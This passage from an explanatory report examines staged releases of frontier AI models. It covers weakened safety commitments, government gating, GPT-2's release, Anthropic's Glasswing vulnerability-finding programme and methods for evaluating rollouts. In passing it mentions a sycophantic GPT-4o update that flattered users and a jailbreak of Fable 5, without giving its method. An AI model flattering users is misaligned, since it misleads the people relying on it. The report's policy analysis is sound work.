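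Revisions usually weakened existing commitments. Of 306 changes to these commitments across 12 revisions, 75 percent weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies' explanations left out 70 percent of weakened commitments, compared with 52 percent of strengthened ones. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold partly by a doubling of the pace of AI research. It dropped the number while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

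The exact percentages are uncertain because Claude models did much of the classification and only Zhu checked it by hand. The models often disagreed about whether an explanation was specific enough, which affects the 64 percent figure more than the 30 percent one. The new texts were also public, so an incomplete explanation doesn't prove that a company wanted to hide anything. But a customer or journalist who reads only the announcement will often miss a weaker promise.

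A developer that changes a gate's criteria after seeing the results can make almost any system pass. Suppose the assistant's payment gate requires 4 million sessions without a wrong payment. In the ninth week, the developer changes this to "an acceptably low rate of wrong payments" and announces that it has clarified its criteria. It can then expand on schedule and truthfully say that it passed its gate. Some changes are reasonable, for example if the bank turns out to be able to reverse nearly every wrong payment, but they should normally apply only from the next stage.

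California requires large developers to publish a changed framework, with a justification, within 30 days, but a short stage could end before then. The EU code asks signatories to explain how and why a framework changed, and requires them to send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Zhu proposes also requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. An auditor who keeps a dated copy of each gate could check this list in a few minutes.

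### Arguments over government gates

CGTN (2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that voluntary frameworks aren't enough and that the government must be able to block dangerous releases. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that it already does so in practice. OpenAI received the government's request shortly after the order that took Fable 5 offline, so it had good reason to think refusing would harm it. Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, summarising a CNBC report, says a White House official denied that the government approves releases and said that companies still decide when and how widely to release their models.

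A government that chooses the first customers can favour its allies. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration that secretly lets one party's national committee, but not the other's, use a new model before an election. Newsday reported that Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute broadly supported the executive order but was concerned that it was vague about how the government would choose trusted partners.

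Developers can favour certain customers too, but they have less power over their critics than a government has. The government also doesn't need to choose customers in order to test a model or limit its use. It could set a maximum number of users and require the developer to fill some places by lottery.

The government may have its own reasons to approve a model too early. Altman confirmed in July that OpenAI was still discussing a possible government stake. A government that owned shares would gain from OpenAI's growth and might be less willing to slow it down. It could also be tempted to delay a competitor. An independent agency with no say over such investments would be a better judge of when to approve a model.

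Cyber defenders lose time when they can't use the best model. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 seemed better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, but the company warned that defenders' advantage might shrink as models improve. Giving vetted defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Glasswing, reduces the problem. But under the executive order, trusted partners get the model only after the government's 30 days, so defenders outside the government have to wait. Letting both groups start on the same day would be better, unless the government has a specific reason to think the partners can't keep the model secure.

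Allies can also lose access, as they did under the order against Fable 5. Conner notes that nobody outside the process knows whether the secret framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the safety evidence may also be weaker, since the UK's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours. Allied institutes could share the testing, which would also ease CAISI's staff shortage.

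For many American officials, the strongest objection to reviewing models before release is competition with China. Reporter.gr says that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, comes close to the leading American models, and that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, warned that the United States could lose its lead through too much bureaucracy. But a review before release doesn't have to slow development. If every model reaches the public 30 days late, the delay stays at 30 days rather than growing with each model. The delay does more harm if the developer needs revenue or feedback from users to build its next model, or if the review has no fixed end.

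Some critics prefer openness to any gate. In a discussion summarised by IBM, the engineer Chris Hay argued for putting everything "out in the wild" so that people can find and fix the real problems. This can work well for faults that are easy to notice and repair, but it is a poor approach to a model that could help someone carry out an attack before anybody has fixed the problem. Another participant, Lauren McHugh Olende, objected that the group with early access to GPT-5.6 was small and largely undisclosed. Publishing the list of partners would answer part of that objection without widening access.

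Better rules could answer several of the other objections. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overturn the decision. According to Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the proposed FRONTIER Act would make large developers publish and follow a framework covering release and internal use, with annual independent audits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should have evidence of AI safety they can verify, rather than having to take it on faith.

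Under public rules of this kind, a developer could propose its own schedule and choose its customers, while a regulator would cap the size of each stage and raise the cap as evidence came in. The developer would know before each stage began what it had to show, and it could go to court if it showed this and the regulator still refused to raise the cap.

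## Judging whether a staged rollout worked

The outcome of a staged rollout alone rarely shows whether the stages helped. Suppose the computer-using assistant reaches all 10 million people and nothing bad happens. The early stages may have exposed a fault that would have harmed thousands of people, or the assistant may have been safe from the start, in which case the delay prevented no harm.

Four narrower questions are easier to answer:

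1. What did people discover during the stage that they hadn't known before?
2. What did they change because of it?
3. How much harm would the same fault have done at full scale?
4. What did the delay cost users and defenders?

In the assistant's first two weeks, three complaints led the developer to discover that it was deleting emails from banks, and the developer moved deleted mail to a recoverable folder. At full release, the fault would have caused about 15,000 losses a week, so if a fix takes a week, the stage prevented about that many. But if the assistant saves each person ten minutes a week, keeping it from 10 million people for two weeks meant they missed out on saving 200 million minutes, or about 220 hours for each loss prevented, so this fault alone did not justify the delay.

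The delay may still have been a good decision, because the developer couldn't have known that deleted emails would be the worst thing it found. If an hour is worth $15, the delay cost $50 million. A 10 percent chance of catching a fault that would have cost users $1 billion would have justified that, even if the fault turned out not to exist. So whether the decision was reasonable at the time and whether the stage turned out to help are worth judging separately.

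A finding of no problems during a stage needs checking, because the monitoring may have missed them. OpenAI tested the sycophantic GPT-4o update in a small trial but found nothing that stopped the launch, because it was looking at the wrong signals. A developer can test its monitoring by planting some faults during the stage and seeing whether the monitoring catches them.

### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues whatever text it is given, but published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It held back the largest, with 1.5 billion, because OpenAI feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, impersonate others and write spam. The version with 355 million parameters followed in May, the one with 774 million in August and the largest on November 5. OpenAI published the parameters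 themselves each time, so it couldn't take any version back. The stages could help only by giving people time to study the weaker versions and prepare for the stronger ones.

During the staged release of GPT-2, OpenAI monitored online forums and worked with researchers at four universities. It saw people discussing misuse but found no direct evidence that anyone had misused the model. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of news stories written by GPT-2. The average score out of 10 was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next largest and 6.91 for the largest. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for extremist ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95 percent of the largest version's text, which the company considered too low to rely on by itself.

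OpenAI published the detector, and it became more willing to release the largest version because that version was only slightly more credible than the one before it. It had set no public threshold for stopping, so it's hard to say whether the last stage could have ended differently.

**The harm at full scale.** Releasing the largest version of GPT-2 earlier would probably have done little extra harm, partly because the smaller versions were already good enough for some kinds of misuse. In late October 2019, days before the final release, a Harvard student named Max Weiss used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to a federal website. They made up more than half of the comments on the proposal, and people who tried to tell them from real ones did no better than chance. Weiss did this as research and told the officials, but someone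 with worse intentions could have done the same without posting about it on a forum. OpenAI's failure to find misuse was therefore fairly weak evidence that there was none.

OpenAI's staged release made researchers wait nine months for the largest model, or about six if they were willing to use a copy. In August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of that model, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making its work harder to reproduce. Hugh Zhang, writing in The Gradient, thought open release would make people distrust generated text, much as the spread of Photoshop had made them distrust pictures.

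Later events partly supported the original worry, though not about GPT-2. In its 2022 account of lessons from GPT-3, OpenAI wrote that the misuse it had seen included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. In 2024 it reported that covert influence campaigns linked to several countries had used its much stronger models, apparently without gaining much of an audience. OpenAI was right about what people would try but overestimated how much GPT-2 would help them. No one can point to a harm that the staging prevented, but it also caused little inconvenience, since few people outside research needed the model. Its most useful product was probably the research on detection and credibility, which OpenAI could have commissioned without promising to publish the weights at the end.

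### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders on April 7, 2026, and released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards, on June 9, so the defenders had a nine-week head start. In June Anthropic also added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. The faults here were in other people's software, so the answer to the second question depends on how many were fixed.

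Anthropic reported on May 22 that, after a month, the original partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws in its systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's update didn't include the total number of flaws the partners had fixed, but Mozilla, at least, made good use of its head start by fixing all 271.

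Progress was much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteer maintainers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and publishes a running count. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, reproduces some of the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| Open-source flaws | May 22 | November 2 |
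|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Eighteen days before Fable 5's public release, maintainers had patched 6 percent of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and 14 percent of the serious ones (75 of 530). Anthropic usually gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes the details of a flaw. A maintainer who received a report on April 7 and used all 90 days would have finished almost four weeks after the release.

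The November share is harder to interpret because many of the reports were recent. But even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by May 22, only 39 percent of those early reports would have been patched more than five months later. The true figure could be somewhat higher, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and some of the early reports may have been duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that in November the company stopped counting duplicates of its own findings.

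Between the two dates, maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week while the number of reported flaws grew by about 150 a week. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the 4,458 that remain, even if Anthropic sent no more. Clearing them in six months would require patching more than seven times as fast. A longer delay before Fable's release would therefore have helped maintainers only a little unless somebody also paid for more people to write patches. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down. When it expanded the project in June, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

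### Independent counts of Glasswing's results

Outside counts are less favourable. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, says that only 217 of Anthropic's findings had been fixed by November, and only 15 of those since September. These numbers come from Anthropic's public ledger, which lists individual findings. The figure of 15 is probably far too low, because the dashboard's total of fixes rose from 421 to 629 over roughly the same period. The ledger reveals a flaw's details only after its disclosure window closes, which may explain part of the gap. VulnCheck also counted 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic in public records, about 0.5 percent of all flaws catalogued in 2026.

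The number of reports also overstates how much danger the scan uncovered. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of these flaws high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. Maintainers had also patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them.

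Anthropic says that outside security firms confirmed 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed. This figure includes bugs that were already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, so it measures whether bugs are real, not whether the reports are useful. The firms had also reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates. In October Anthropic introduced a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had assessed 25 by early November. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 19 of those 25 weren't vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Curl is only one project, and an unusually well-examined one, but every false report takes time that Stenberg could have spent on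 a real flaw.

The harm prevented by the head start is the hardest result to measure. The best single example is a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, that would have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked genuine. The maintainers have patched it. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But attackers might have used so few because defenders patched the flaws first, and most catalogued flaws are never used in attacks. To learn more from this figure, VulnCheck would have to compare it with the rate for similar flaws that other people found.

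A patch also protects only those who install it. In TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*, Jim Reavis, head of the Cloud Security Alliance, warns that a published patch gives attackers a complete blueprint for attacking everyone who hasn't updated. Anthropic's count stops when the maintainer releases a patch, so it doesn't show how many people were protected before June 9.

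The delay mainly hurt defenders outside the project, who went without the model for nine weeks and then got a public version that blocked most security work until September. Many used weaker models in the meantime. Business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could use. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to companies fixing their own code.

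Security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models, and in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* he objects that Anthropic asked people to trust it instead of releasing the details. Mozilla's results suggest that Mythos was much better than Anthropic's earlier model, though Mozilla may also have searched harder when it used Mythos. Anthropic has good reason to keep the details secret while flaws remain unpatched, but it could publish how many serious flaws each partner has fixed without describing any of them.

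On this evidence, the limited stage probably did more good than harm. It helped most where the people who received the model could also change the code. To prepare for cases where they couldn't, Anthropic could have agreed with maintainers in March on how many reports the maintainers could handle. It could also have made the wider release depend partly on the share of serious flaws fixed in the most important projects.

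### What experts think of staging

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk. One measure was to deploy powerful models in stages.

| Risk | Agree that staging would reduce it | Rank among 27 measures |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption of critical sectors | 59% | 21st |
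| Harm to democratic processes | 51% | 14th |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 62% | 22nd |
| Bias and discrimination | 58% | 14th |

Most respondents thought staging would help, but it ranked near the bottom of the measures for critical sectors and for weapons risks. The low rank for weapons seems reasonable, because a small group of early users is unlikely to include someone trying to make a biological weapon, and a single success would be a catastrophe. Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information got the most support overall, with 70 to 91 percent agreement depending on the risk. Audits by outsiders before deployment got 62 to 87 percent.

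These measures complement each other, since incident reports are part of what makes a stage informative. Some respondents also pointed out that assessments before deployment can't predict every risk, especially unforeseen or fast-changing ones, which is the main reason to deploy in stages.

The survey measured what respondents expected of staging rather than how well it had worked. Uuk and colleagues told them to assume that every measure was legally required, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator. Staging often meets none of these conditions, so the ratings may be too high. Only a quarter of the experts contacted replied, and 8 percent of the respondents worked in industry, where people know most about the downsides of delay.

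In an earlier survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 51 experts on average agreed with all 50 proposed practices. This agreement is encouraging but doesn't help a developer choose between them. MIT's newer survey, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ranks the risks themselves, and its experts assigned primary responsibility for addressing them to frontier developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies. A survey of how many weeks of delay experts would accept for a given reduction in harm would be more useful for setting a schedule.

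### Random early access

The four questions work best when somebody has noticed a fault. To find harms that nobody has traced to the system, a developer can choose early users from the waiting list by lottery and compare them with the people still waiting.

Suppose 1 percent of people lose money to fraud in any two months, and the assistant raises this to 1.2 percent because it sometimes trusts fake shops. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the developer needs to survey about 43,000 people in each group, so the second stage, with 50,000 users, is large enough. With 1,000 people in each group, the developer could reliably detect the effect only if the assistant raised the rate to about 2.7 percent or more.

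The comparison works only for fairly common harms. No survey of this size would reveal a harm that happens once in a million sessions.

Without a lottery, the comparison could mislead, because keen early users may shop online more and so lose more money to fraud, with or without the assistant.

### Comparing groups admitted at different times

A developer that admits people in waves can compare each new group with those still waiting. Suppose fraud among the first group rises from 10 to 13 cases per 1,000 people after they get access. Among people still waiting, it rises from 10 to 12 over the same months because fraud is becoming more common everywhere. The estimated effect of the assistant is 3 − 2 = 1 extra case per 1,000, whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would give 3.

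This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the assistant. That is reasonable if a lottery decided who got access first, but much less so if early access went to cybersecurity experts. Argon's first users, for example, would have been a poor comparison group for the public.

The comparison also ends once everyone has access. If the assistant gradually makes people worse at managing their own money, the developer may need a year to notice, and by then nobody is left on the waiting list. The developer could offer to pay a small random group to wait longer. A few thousand people would be enough to detect a large effect, and the other 10 million wouldn't have to wait.

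### When effects spread between users

Both comparisons assume that one person's access doesn't affect anyone else. Suppose everyone in a town waits 7 days for a doctor's appointment. Then half the people get the assistant, which finds them earlier appointments by taking every cancellation as soon as it appears. Users now wait 5 days and everyone else waits 9. Comparing the two groups would suggest that the assistant saves 4 days, but once everyone has it, they will all wait 7 days again.

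Similarly, comparing people with and without access to the AI system can miss harm that affects both groups, as when an overloaded booking site shuts everyone out. It can also miss benefits that spread beyond those with access. When a Glasswing partner fixed a flaw in a shared library, the fix also protected companies that had never used Mythos, so comparing partners with other companies would understate the project's value.

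A partial solution is to randomise whole towns or companies instead of individuals. The developer could give the assistant to everyone in ten towns and nobody in ten others, then compare waiting times. This captures effects within a town, but however many people live there, the comparison has only 20 independent units, so it can detect only large effects. The comparison also fails if the effects cross town borders, as they would if all 20 towns used the same booking site.

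Randomisation could also help show how to get flaws fixed faster, a question Glasswing left open. Withholding reports of serious flaws from some projects would be hard to justify. But if Anthropic could afford paid help for only 100 of 200 overburdened projects, it could choose them by lottery and compare the share of flaws patched in each group after 90 days. The result would be imperfect because the projects share some code, but it would be much better than the present guesswork.

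### The case for releasing widely at once

Some people think staging mostly delays the discovery of faults, because a wide release lets more users try more things and lets outside researchers test a system that would otherwise be open only to the developer's chosen partners. Programmers make a similar argument about open-source software, that bugs are easier to find and fix when more people examine the code.

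The argument about speed is right. In the earlier example of feedback delay, full release revealed a rare harm about ten weeks sooner than a stage of 50,000 people did, and it led to only about 14 more harms if the developer could fix the fault within a day. Finding the fault sooner is worth those extra harms when each one is minor.

Recent releases provide some support for releasing widely to find faults. The GPT-4o update's fault became obvious within two days of the update reaching everyone, and users noticed Fable 5's false positives at once. But neither case shows that the release had to be so wide. OpenAI's small trial missed the fault because of what it measured, and a release to 10,000 randomly chosen users would have revealed most of Fable 5's false positives within a week.

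Glasswing is evidence against the saying "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," at least in its simple form. Mythos found flaws in open-source code that anyone could have read, including some code that had been widely used for many years, so public access hadn't ensured that competent people were looking. The project also showed that people can find flaws much faster than they can fix them. When that happens, finding even more flaws sooner brings little benefit and may help attackers.

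Developers could make the question much easier to settle by publishing a short record of each serious fault, giving the stage at which it was first noticed, the number of sessions up to then, and the harm it did before it was fixed. The case for wide release would be strong if these records showed that well-monitored stages with randomly chosen users kept missing faults that appeared within days of full release, and that those faults usually did little damage. If small stages caught most of the serious faults, or if even a few of the missed ones did irreparable damage, the case would be weak.

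For models that find software flaws, the most informative measure is how many flaws defenders fix before attackers use them. Since September, anyone has been able to search for flaws with Fable 5.1. If attackers still use very few of the flaws found with it, and defenders outside Glasswing fix many more than before, Anthropic could probably have opened this ability to everyone sooner. If attacks on newly found flaws increase while patches still lag, the restrictions were worth having, and the next model of this kind should come with more help for people who write patches.
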